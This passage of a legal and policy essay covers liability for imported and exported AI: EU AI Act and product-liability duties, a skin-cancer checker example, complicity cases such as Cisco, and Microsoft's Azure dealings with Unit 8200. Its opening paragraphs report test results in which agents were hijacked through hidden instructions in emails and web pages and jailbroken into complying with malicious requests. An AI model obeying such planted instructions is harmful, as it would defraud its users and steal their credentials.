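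Official evidence indicates that the risk lies partly in the weights themselves. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. One test measured hijacking, in which an AI agent reads an email or web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and obeys them instead of its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those built on the American models tested. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

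CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American technology, and Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority, so a buyer would also want independent tests. The models are also more than a year old, and newer Chinese ones may perform differently. But the gaps are so large that the choice of tests alone probably doesn't explain them, and running the weights locally would not close them.

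A model that complies with malicious requests mainly endangers third parties, and an importer that uses it honestly may never notice the weakness. A model that strangers can hijack endangers the importer and its customers, but the importer can do a good deal to reduce that danger. For example, a bank in Jakarta that runs a DeepSeek model on its own server to answer customers' letters should not also let it transfer money. If someone finds a new way to hijack the model, DeepSeek may publish a better version but cannot install it on the bank's server.

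## The importer's liability for a faulty foreign AI product

When a security agency uses a face-search system to find the people it is looking for, the product has worked as its user intended, and the exporter's responsibility depends largely on what it knew about the agency. A scan-reading system that misses a tumour, by contrast, has failed to do what the hospital bought it to do. The patient often has no realistic way to sue the company that made it, because the company is in another country.

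The European Union makes somebody inside the Union answerable for a faulty foreign product. The aim, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*, is that a consumer can always find at least one party to claim against, however complicated the supply chain. EU law has made importers liable for defective goods since 1985, and two newer laws extend their responsibilities. The AI Act sets out what importers must check before they sell a system, and the new Product Liability Directive makes them pay if a defective one injures somebody, even if they checked everything.

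### What importers and distributors must check

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are used in sensitive fields listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I. The company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is the "provider". A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU to keep documents and deal with the authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act.

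An importer is a company in the Union that puts a system on the market there under a foreign company's name. Before doing so it must verify four things, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 23 Obligations of Importers* sets out:

- the provider has carried out the required conformity assessment, which tests the system against the Act;
- the provider has drawn up the technical documentation;
- the system carries the CE mark and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions for use;
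- the provider has appointed an authorised representative.

Under *Article 23 Obligations of Importers*, an importer with good reason to think that a system breaks the rules may not sell it until the provider has fixed it. The importer must also put its own name and address on the system or its papers and keep records for ten years. If an authority asks, the importer must hand over the documents and help to reduce any danger. Distributors, who sell the system on, have lighter duties under *Article 24*. They must check the mark and the papers, and hold a system back if the information they already have gives them reason to doubt that it complies.

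These are mostly checks on paperwork, and an importer can complete all of them without running the system on a single patient. A small trading company can therefore meet the duty, but importers will find missing documents much more often than misleading ones.

A company can also take on the provider's duties unintentionally. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A Dublin company that buys a general image-recognition system from California and sells it as a skin-cancer checker is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of what the Californian seller intended. What counts as a "substantial" modification is less clear. The Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on this in June 2026, according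 to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products. CMS lists medical devices among the products with the later date.

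The amendment also confirmed a generous exception for existing products. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A scanner that first goes on sale in July 2028 could stay outside these rules for years. The exception saves makers from reassessing products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to leave a design unchanged, which is an odd incentive for medical software.

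### Who pays when the product injures someone

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but was corrected in May 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for some time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out.

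Liability under the Directive is strict. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless. She may be able to claim against several companies:

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| The maker of the product | Always, wherever it is based |
| The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside a scanner | When the scanner's maker built the component in or agreed to its addition |
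| The importer, and the maker's authorised representative | When the maker is outside the Union |
| A fulfilment company, which stores and dispatches goods for others | When the maker is outside the Union and there is no importer or representative inside it |
| A distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace | When no liable company in the Union can be found and it fails, within a month of being asked, to name one or its own supplier |

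The importer is liable alongside a foreign maker, so a patient can claim the full amount directly from the importer. Lawyers sometimes describe the claimant as moving down a list, but the patient does not have to pursue the maker first. An importer that pays can try to recover the money from the maker, but it cannot use a contract to escape liability to the patient.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses, its instructions, the needs of the people it is meant for, and its ability to keep learning after the sale. The importer's position is hardest when the defect arises after the product goes on the market. A seller can normally defend itself by showing that the product was sound at that point, but this defence fails if the defect was caused by a software update,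 or the lack of a necessary one, within the maker's control. An importer may therefore have to pay for harm caused by a faulty update, even if it never saw the update.

Claimants also get help with proof. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose it, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it malfunctioned in an obvious way. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link can get either presumption by showing that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

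The Directive compensates individuals only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If the police detain a man because of a wrong match, his loss of liberty is not covered, so he would have a claim only if the experience also made him ill. Suing the chip designer would not help him either, because a chip that correctly runs a bad model is not a defective component. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make other claims easier but withdrew it in 2025, leaving those claims to national law.

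Software downloaded directly from a foreign maker also leaves a gap. If a person in Lyon downloads a health app from its maker in Texas, the maker itself has put the app on the Union market, and no importer or warehouse is involved. The user may then have only the foreign maker to sue, unless another law requires the company to appoint a representative, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems.

A directive instructs governments to pass laws, and an injured person generally can't rely on it against a private company until her own country has done so. The deadline was 9 December 2026. By June only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other states (Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden) had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Others may have followed since, but Matheson's *The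 New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, although its government said it would be on time. In a country that is late, the old rules still apply. They also make importers liable, but they were written for physical goods and it is doubtful how far they cover software.

### A skin-cancer checker in Brussels

Suppose a US company makes software that examines photographs of skin and flags likely cancers. It trained the software mostly on light-skinned patients. In 2029, a Rotterdam company imports the software as a new product and sells it to a hospital in Brussels, where both laws apply by then.

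Of every 100 patients at the hospital who have skin cancer, 80 are light-skinned and 20 are dark-skinned. The system catches 95% of the cancers in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one:

(80 × 0.95) + (20 × 0.70) = 76 + 14 = 90

The brochure's 90% detection rate for cancer is accurate overall, but the system misses one in twenty cancers in one group of patients and nearly one in three in the other.

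The importer makes the checks the AI Act requires and finds the assessment, documents, CE mark and representative all in place, so it sells the system lawfully. The maker has probably broken the Act's requirement that training data adequately represent the intended patients, but this may not be obvious from documents that report only the overall figure. When the hospital notices the pattern, the importer has to cooperate with the authorities, who can order the system off the market. The Act therefore protects future patients reasonably well, but it does not compensate those already harmed.

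A dark-skinned woman whose cancer the system missed therefore sues the importer under the Directive. She asks for the test results broken down by skin colour. The importer may not have them, and it has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. But she can point to the breach of the rule on training data, which leads the court to presume a defect. Or she can use the hospital's records to show that a defect is likely.

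She also has to connect the defect to her own missed diagnosis, since a system without the defect would still miss some cancers. In her group the system missed 6 cancers out of 20, but it would have missed only 1 if it had worked as well for them as for everyone else. The defect therefore explains about five of the six misses, and the presumption of causation seems fair. It would be less fair if the system had caught 91% of cancers in her group. The miss rate would then be 9% rather than 5%, the defect would explain only four misses in nine, and the importer could use the same arithmetic to rebut the presumption.

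The importer's other defences are weak. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the system went on sale, but a test on a few hundred dark-skinned patients would have revealed it. It could blame the dermatologist who trusted the result, but another person's mistake does not reduce what the importer owes the patient. A prominent warning that the maker had not tested the system on dark skin would help more, though a court would ask why the importer then sold it for general use in Brussels. The patient would still have to prove how much harm the delay did.

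A hospital that tries to correct the bias itself by retraining the system on photographs of its own patients may have substantially modified it, and could become the provider under the AI Act and the maker under the Directive. It could still escape liability for a defect in a part it had not changed. Even so, a cautious hospital might prefer to leave the biased version alone, so the missing guidelines on modification matter in practice.

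If the same system had gone on sale in January 2027, the Directive would have covered it, but the AI Act's duties for medical devices would not have applied for about another 19 months. The woman could not have relied on the Act's rule on training data. She could still have pointed to EU medical-device law, which already requires clinical evidence, but her case would have been harder.

### Is it fair to make the importer pay?

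The Rotterdam company can reasonably complain that it is paying for someone else's mistake, since it did not train the system, may be unable to inspect the model, and followed every instruction it was given.

An international survey gives the complaint some support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts, over three rounds in late 2025, who was most responsible for addressing each of 24 kinds of risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, general-purpose AI developers and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had median scores of 4 to 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. One expert wrote that giving them responsibility risked "reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability."

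The survey listed only seven types of actor: general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users, and affected people. It left out importers, exporters and distributors, and its category for governments did not separate exporting states from receiving ones. The experts weren't asked about importer liability, so they can't have rejected it. About 79% of them came from Europe or North America, so their answers are also weak evidence of what people in most importing countries want. And the survey asked who should deal with a risk, but the party best able to prevent an injury may not be the one from whom a patient can most easily collect compensation.

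The better defence of the importer's liability is that somebody has to seek compensation from the American maker, and the importer is in a much stronger position to do so than a woman with cancer. The importer has a contract with the maker, can demand an indemnity before signing, and can stop ordering. It also chose to make money by bringing the product into the Union. This defence depends on the importer having money. If the importer is a two-person company with no assets, suing it helps her no more than suing a maker in California, and the Directive does not require importers to carry insurance. The Directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot collect.

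Businesses also object that liability raises prices or keeps products off the market. Liability does add costs, and Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* predicts that companies will need more resources for risk assessment and safety testing. It is not yet known whether these costs are large, and the EU's first evaluation of the Directive's costs and benefits is due by December 2030. The EU has already conceded that the AI Act's compliance burden was heavier than it expected, but that burden comes from checks before a sale rather than compensation after an injury.

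A rough example suggests that the objection that liability raises prices is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the importer supplies 200 hospitals at €50,000 a year each, earning €10 million, and expects to pay two claims a year of €200,000 each. If it passes on the whole €400,000, its price rises by 4%. Without the rule, the two patients and their health insurers would have borne the same €400,000, and the importer would have had less reason to ask how the system performs on dark skin.

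The objection that companies will not sell their products there is more serious, because the cost of checks is largely fixed. If the checks cost €500,000, that is €2,500 for each of 200 hospitals. In a country with only five interested hospitals, it is €100,000 each, or twice the annual price of the system. The EU can set demanding rules partly because its market is enormous. If a small country copied them alone, companies might not apply. If that country has hardly any dermatologists, a checker that catches 70% of cancers could be far better than what its patients have now. Such a country would do better to accept the EU's assessment as a starting point and ask only for evidence about its own population.

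### The same system where neither law applies

The example is realistic. Oweke writes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that cancer-detection systems trained on data from rich countries continue to misdiagnose patients across the Global South, whose skin tones and diseases were missing from the data. In such a country, 95 of every 100 skin cancer patients might be dark-skinned, and the system in the example would detect the cancer in only about 71 of the 100.

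Suppose that this country has ordinary negligence law, but no AI law and no strict liability for software. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, divide responses to harm from AI supply chains into the four kinds in their title. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention acts before it happens. Applied to the skin-cancer checker, the comparison looks like this:

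| Response | In Brussels in 2029 | In the country without the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The maker must use suitable training data, and the importer must refuse a system without the right papers | The hospital can run its own tests, if it has the staff |
| Recourse | Authorities can order the system off the market, and the importer must help them | The hospital can stop using it, if it notices the problem |
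| Repair | The maker and the importer stay liable if a necessary safety update never comes | The maker corrects it if the contract says so, or if it wants to |
| Reparation | The patient can sue the importer without proving carelessness | The patient must prove that the hospital, the seller or a foreign maker was careless |

When a hospital's imported AI product harms a patient, compensation is the remedy the patient is most likely to lose entirely. To prove carelessness, the patient needs the maker's test results, and a local court may have no practical way to get them from a company in the United States. The patient can sue the hospital locally, but the hospital can argue that it bought a respected product and followed the instructions. Recourse still exists formally, but a hospital that sees only a few cancers a year may take a long time to notice a pattern of errors.

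Buying the system from a European maker would not change this. The Directive covers products on the Union market. If the patient sued in Paris, the court would usually apply the law of her own country under EU rules on cross-border claims, provided the product was sold there, and she would lose as she would at home.

Rich countries can also have gaps in their liability law. Britain has strict liability for defective goods, but it is uncertain whether this covers software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 that strict liability should cover software and AI, and plans a final report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

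### Exporting what is banned at home

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. It does not appear to stop a company in the Union from building such a system and selling it only abroad. The bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and the Act defines the first two by reference to the Union. The Act's list of who it covers, reproduced on agora.eto.tech, includes foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the Union, but it has no equivalent entry for Union companies whose systems produce output for use elsewhere.

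The list does include any deployer based in the Union. A Spanish company that ran a scoring system itself for a foreign city might therefore break the ban, while one that sold the city the software would not. The 2026 amendment added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and for providers that ban again covers only placing a system on the market or putting it into service.

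When negotiators agreed the EU's AI Act in December 2023, Amnesty International criticised its lack of an export ban as a double standard that lets European companies profit abroad from technology the Union considers too harmful for its own people. The main legal reply is that the Act regulates the Union's internal market, and that a ban on exports belongs in trade law, under which the EU already licenses exports of some surveillance technology. A political reply is that the Union should not decide for other countries which uses of AI they may permit.

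The legal reply accounts for the ban's absence from this law, but it doesn't justify leaving the ban out of the EU's trade rules as well. The political reply is stronger for some bans than for others. Countries can reasonably disagree about whether an employer may use software to read its workers' moods. It is much harder to see what legitimate choice the EU would override by stopping the export of a system designed to make sexual images of women without their consent.

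For the contested cases, the EU could require exporters to obtain the importing state's informed consent first, as a treaty already does for certain hazardous chemicals. This would suit a mood-reading system that a private employer wants to buy, but it would do little about social scoring, because the government that gives the consent is likely to be the customer.

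## The exporter's part in abuses committed by its customer

A government asked to consent to an import may want the system for its own police. If a state buys face-search software to find members of a banned religion, and the software finds them, the buyer has no reason to complain of a defect. Any legal claim against the exporter then has to rest on complicity in what the police do. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding, but they cover many cases that no court will hear.

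### What makes a company an accomplice

The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023) has one of the fullest recent accounts of when a company becomes an accomplice under international law. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.) The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2026 on a different ground, so victims can no longer sue on the strength of it. But the judges took their test mainly from war-crimes trials, which the reversal doesn't affect. Under that test, a company is an accomplice if:

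1. somebody else committed a serious violation of international law, such as torture;
2. the company gave assistance of some kind;
3. the assistance had a substantial effect on the violation;
4. the company knew that it was assisting, or was aware of a substantial likelihood that it would.

The first condition excludes some abuses that may be illegal under local law. In 2004 the US Supreme Court refused to let a Mexican doctor sue under international law over an abduction in which his captors had held him for less than a day. If the security agency in the Malaysian case holds a man overnight because of a wrong match, he may have a claim under local law, but the agency has probably not committed an international wrong in which the chip designer could be complicit. Holding him for a year because of his religion probably would be such a wrong.

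Ordinary goods can count as assistance to a crime. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy for selling Zyklon B, a delousing agent, to the SS, which used it to murder prisoners. The court that convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for his part in Sierra Leone's civil war held that even satellite phones could count, depending on their actual effect. Assistance could also count if it served other purposes besides crime. A guesthouse that Taylor provided was used for peace talks as well as for moving weapons.

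War-crimes courts require assistance to have a substantial effect on the crime, which is a stricter standard than the NESS test of causation. The chip factory's electricity supplier meets the NESS test, but no war-crimes court would convict it. In 2013, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal tried to narrow liability further by requiring assistance to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, which would have protected nearly every seller of general-purpose equipment. Other judges at the same tribunal rejected that requirement eleven months later.

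### Knowing about the abuse and wanting it

Courts disagree most about the fourth condition. The Ninth Circuit required only knowledge, as most war-crimes courts have. After World War II, American judges acquitted managers of the chemical company I.G. Farben over poison gas because the evidence didn't show that they knew what the SS was doing with it. But the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Two other American appeals courts also adopted purpose as their test.

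The treaty doesn't define purpose. Some lawyers read the word strictly and say the accomplice must want the crime to happen. Others think the accomplice need only know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The table applies each test to a company that sells face-search software to a police force, which then imprisons members of a religious minority.

| What the seller had in mind | Accomplice under a knowledge test? | Under a loose purpose test? | Under a strict purpose test? |
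|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted the minority imprisoned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It was sure that this would happen but wanted only the money | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| It thought this likely and wanted only the money | Yes | Probably not | No |
| It knew that a few of its 500 customers would do such things, but not which ones | Probably not | No | No |

Most companies belong in the lower three rows, because hardly any exporter cares whether a foreign police force catches the people it is looking for. A strict purpose test would therefore clear almost every commercial seller, including one that knew exactly what its customer was doing.

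A charity that trucks food into a besieged town may know that soldiers will take some of it, and a telephone company knows that the secret police make calls. A knowledge test could hold both of them responsible if courts were careless about what counts as a substantial effect. A purpose test avoids this problem but has a serious drawback. It seems better to keep the knowledge test and require that the knowledge concern a particular customer and that the effect be large.

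France's highest court considered a similar question in 2021, in a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria. It held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know that the principal is committing or will commit them, but need not share the principal's aims.

The Ninth Circuit thought Cisco could well have failed even a purpose test. A company that tailors its product to a customer's abusive aim to win the contract has, in a sense, adopted that aim.

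### Cisco and the Golden Shield

China's government banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999. In 2011, members of the movement sued the American company Cisco over the Golden Shield, an internet surveillance system. They said Chinese security officers had used it to find, detain and torture them. Cisco calls the allegations unfounded and offensive, according to AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*. The case ended after 15 years, before any court had heard evidence, so the allegations remain unproven.

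The allegations against Cisco are unusually specific, though. The plaintiffs claimed that Cisco's engineers in California designed a system to recognise Falun Gong members from their patterns of internet use, and kept supporting and extending it for years. One Cisco presentation allegedly listed the *douzheng* (persecution campaign) of Falun Gong among the system's key purposes. Shareholders raised human rights concerns in seven different years between 2002 and 2010. Cisco also allegedly built a later video system that, combined with face recognition, became a main way to identify members at protests and religious gatherings. According to the plaintiffs, Chinese engineers could not then have built such a system themselves. If so, the usual excuse that another supplier would have stepped in holds only if another foreign company would have done so.

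The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. The statute does not list the claims, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2004 that judges could recognise new ones only in limited circumstances.

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that courts could no longer create new claims of this kind. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two main reasons. Such claims almost always require a court to judge the conduct of foreign governments, which risks trouble for American foreign policy, and it is for Congress to decide who may sue for what. Barrett left in place three kinds of claim familiar in the eighteenth century: piracy, offences against ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct. Since courts could not create a claim for torture or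 persecution, they could not create one for aiding those abuses either.

One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Under the Act, an individual who "subjects" someone to torture is liable. The justices held by eight to one that the Act does not cover a person who only helps a torturer.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, answered the foreign-policy argument with the facts of the case. Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit, as it had to an earlier one against Chinese officials. A damages claim against a company in San Jose seems unlikely to have offended Beijing more than those condemnations did. But the Trump administration sided with Cisco, and a court that distrusts its own judgement in foreign affairs has some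 reason to listen to the government. The argument about Congress is harder to answer case by case, because it doesn't depend on the facts.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), no justice decided whether Cisco's alleged conduct was complicity. Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting. It had also asked the Court to settle whether knowledge is enough for that liability, but the order accepting the case left that question out. The ruling changed who can take an American company to court, but it is not permission to build such systems.

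That change is large. David Scheffer, who led the American negotiators on the Rome Statute and supported the plaintiffs, complains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the justices "nullified any effective examination under federal law" of the claims. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that had filed a brief for reversal, welcomed the end of what it saw as a threat of "massive liability" for other people's abuses. Three weeks after the ruling, CACI (2026), an American contractor that former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq sued over torture, cited it in its appeal.

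Congress could pass a law restoring such claims. Meanwhile, foreign victims can try ordinary claims such as negligence under the law of an American state, though proof and distance make these difficult. Some can also turn to courts in other countries. In 2021 French judges placed executives of the company Amesys under formal investigation for complicity in torture, over internet surveillance equipment the company had supplied to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

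### Whether a lawful export can be complicity

Cisco also relied on the limits of US export controls, a defence that matters to anyone who exports AI. US rules required a licence to send police equipment such as batons, whips and shields to China, and Congress suspended those licences after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Neither the rules nor the suspension covered networking equipment. Cisco argued that this omission reflected a deliberate balance between trade and human rights, and that it was entitled to rely on that balance.

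The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The rules did not regulate networking equipment at all, so officials had never weighed up a sale like Cisco's. A decision to leave a product out of a licensing list is different from a decision that any use of it is acceptable. (The result of the rules was that an exporter needed permission to send China a whip but not a national surveillance system.)

An exporter with a licence is in a better position because an official has at least reviewed the transaction, but how much better depends on what the official looked for. BIS reviews applications to export advanced chips mainly for threats to the United States, so its approval is weak evidence that the buyer will respect people's rights.

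### Smith & Wesson and the unnamed dealers

Mexico has very strict gun laws, but it also has a great many American guns. In 2021 its government sued several American gun makers, including Smith & Wesson, and one distributor, arguing that they had failed to take reasonable care to keep their products from traffickers (Celis, 2025, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (Mexico)*).

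A 2005 American statute generally protects gun makers from being sued over crimes committed with their guns. A maker loses this protection if it knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and the breach is a proximate cause of the harm. Mexico tried to use this exception by arguing that gun makers had aided and abetted dealers who knowingly sold to traffickers. The legal question was therefore whether a maker becomes an accomplice by continuing to supply dealers when it knows that some of them break the law.

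In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against gun manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice of independent dealers by failing to make them obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Howe (2025) reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that Mexico had not named the dealers whom the manufacturers allegedly helped to break the law. It had complained of industry-wide practices that were lawful in themselves.

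Mexico's complaint closely resembles one that someone might bring against the chip designer with 500 data-centre customers, a few of which are almost certainly bad. By Kagan's reasoning, the designer is not an accomplice to any of them, because knowing in general that some customers commit crimes does not amount to taking part in a particular crime.

The ruling concerns American law on aiding and abetting, not international law, and it depended on what Mexico alleged in its complaint. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that gun makers can still be sued in some circumstances. A maker that kept supplying a particular dealer after learning that traffickers bought its guns there would have a much weaker defense, as would a chip designer that kept supplying an operator it knew was using its chips to commit abuses.

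### Causing, contributing and being linked

Complicity has no degrees, and it requires a serious wrong. The Guiding Principles apply to any harm to human rights and distinguish three degrees of company involvement. They also rely on "leverage", a company's ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm.

| Degree of involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A company runs a city's camera network and itself flags people for arrest by their ethnicity | Stop, and provide a remedy |
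| It contributes to the harm | A company adapts software so that the police can do this | Stop its contribution, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to provide a remedy |
| It has a direct link to the harm through its products or business relationships | A company's ordinary servers run the software | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

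Under the Principles, a company with only a direct link to the abuse has no duty to compensate anyone, though it may choose to. If it cannot easily replace the customer, it may stay for a while, but it must show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. The more severe the abuse, the sooner it should expect to leave. It must also consider whether leaving would hurt people. For example, a cloud company that cuts off a health ministry to punish the police may not protect anyone's rights.

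The scale has no sharp boundary between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Principles, described a continuum in 2017. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts to prevent it were. A company can therefore move along the scale without changing its product if it learns of the harm and does nothing.

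A seller of general-purpose chips normally has at most a direct link to a customer's abuse, because it did not encourage the abuse and usually doesn't know of it. The link can exist even if the chips passed through several resellers, since "direct" describes the connection between the product and the harm. The designer in the Malaysian case should use its leverage over the operator, perhaps by making the next shipment conditional on better screening. Under the Principles, it owes the detainees nothing unless it ignored warnings.

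A cloud company starts in the same position, but that position can change much faster because the company provides its service every day and can stop. Once it has good evidence that a customer is committing abuses, it can reasonably take a few weeks to investigate. If it then carries on as before, it is contributing to the harm, which becomes increasingly difficult to describe as the customer's alone.

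A company that adapts a system to single out a minority contributes to its customer's abuses from the first day. In 2020 the research firm IPVM published a Huawei document recording that face-recognition software from another Chinese company, Megvii, had passed a test of a "Uyghur alarm". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whom China has detained in huge numbers. Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the function in practice. Even so, it is hard to think of a customer who would have a legitimate use for it. A company that sold it to the police could also be legally complicit if the police used it to commit serious abuses.

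The EU turned part of the Principles into law in a 2024 directive on due diligence by large companies. After a sale, the directive covers little more than distribution, transport and storage on the company's behalf. It does not cover what customers do with the product, and it excludes the distribution of export-controlled goods once a state has authorised the export. A French maker of surveillance software can therefore have serious responsibilities under the Principles that the directive does not enforce.

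### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Amnesty International describes a system that stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Some of the Guardian's sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes. The Guardian also reported that Microsoft's engineers had helped build a separate, secure area of Azure for the unit.

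Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. It admitted, however, that it could not see everything its customers did.

Microsoft investigated again after the Guardian's report, and its vice chair, Brad Smith, told employees the results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said that two principles had guided the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open its customers' content in this kind of investigation. Its staff had therefore read the company's own accounts, documents and emails but none of the unit's files. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.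 Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

Smith's statement is narrower than the headlines about it. He gave Microsoft's terms of service as the basis for the decision. He did not say that the surveillance was unlawful or that Microsoft had contributed to it, and he did not confirm the report about air strikes. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and still supplies other products to the defence ministry.

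It is also unclear how much surveillance the decision prevented. According to Guardian extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. If the sources are right, one cloud company's refusal delayed the unit but did not stop it, though moving that much data in a hurry is itself a burden.

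Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter, published on 10 October, in which Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and other groups asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that was "contributing to" grave abuses by the Israeli military and other state bodies. The word "contributing" matters because a company that has contributed to abuses should help to provide a remedy, while one that is only linked to them need not. In November, Microsoft gave its employees a new way to report concerns about how customers use its technology. In December, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data-protection regulator to investigate the company's handling of the recordings.

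Where Microsoft falls on the scale before August 2025 depends on facts that outsiders can't check. It was only linked to the abuses if its engineers just set up secure storage, as they might for a bank, but it contributed to them if the engineers knew the storage was for the calls of a whole population. Microsoft had specific notice from August and took about seven weeks to act. That seems reasonably quick for a company of its size, although the earlier review had missed all this.

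Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its promises to customers. Customers have good reasons to want those promises, since reading a hospital's files to look for abuses would itself be an abuse. But a company that does not read its customers' files depends on leaks to learn what is in them, and information about most military units does not leak to newspapers. The company can learn more from its own records, as Microsoft's second review showed. If a military intelligence customer's storage grows to many times what an office needs, the provider has reason to ask why, without waiting for a press report.

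### Article 5 of the EU's export regulation

The EU's rules for exports with both civilian and military uses, Regulation 2021/821, address repression more directly than American chip controls do. Exporters of certain listed surveillance products, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls, always need a licence. Article 5 extends the controls to unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems.

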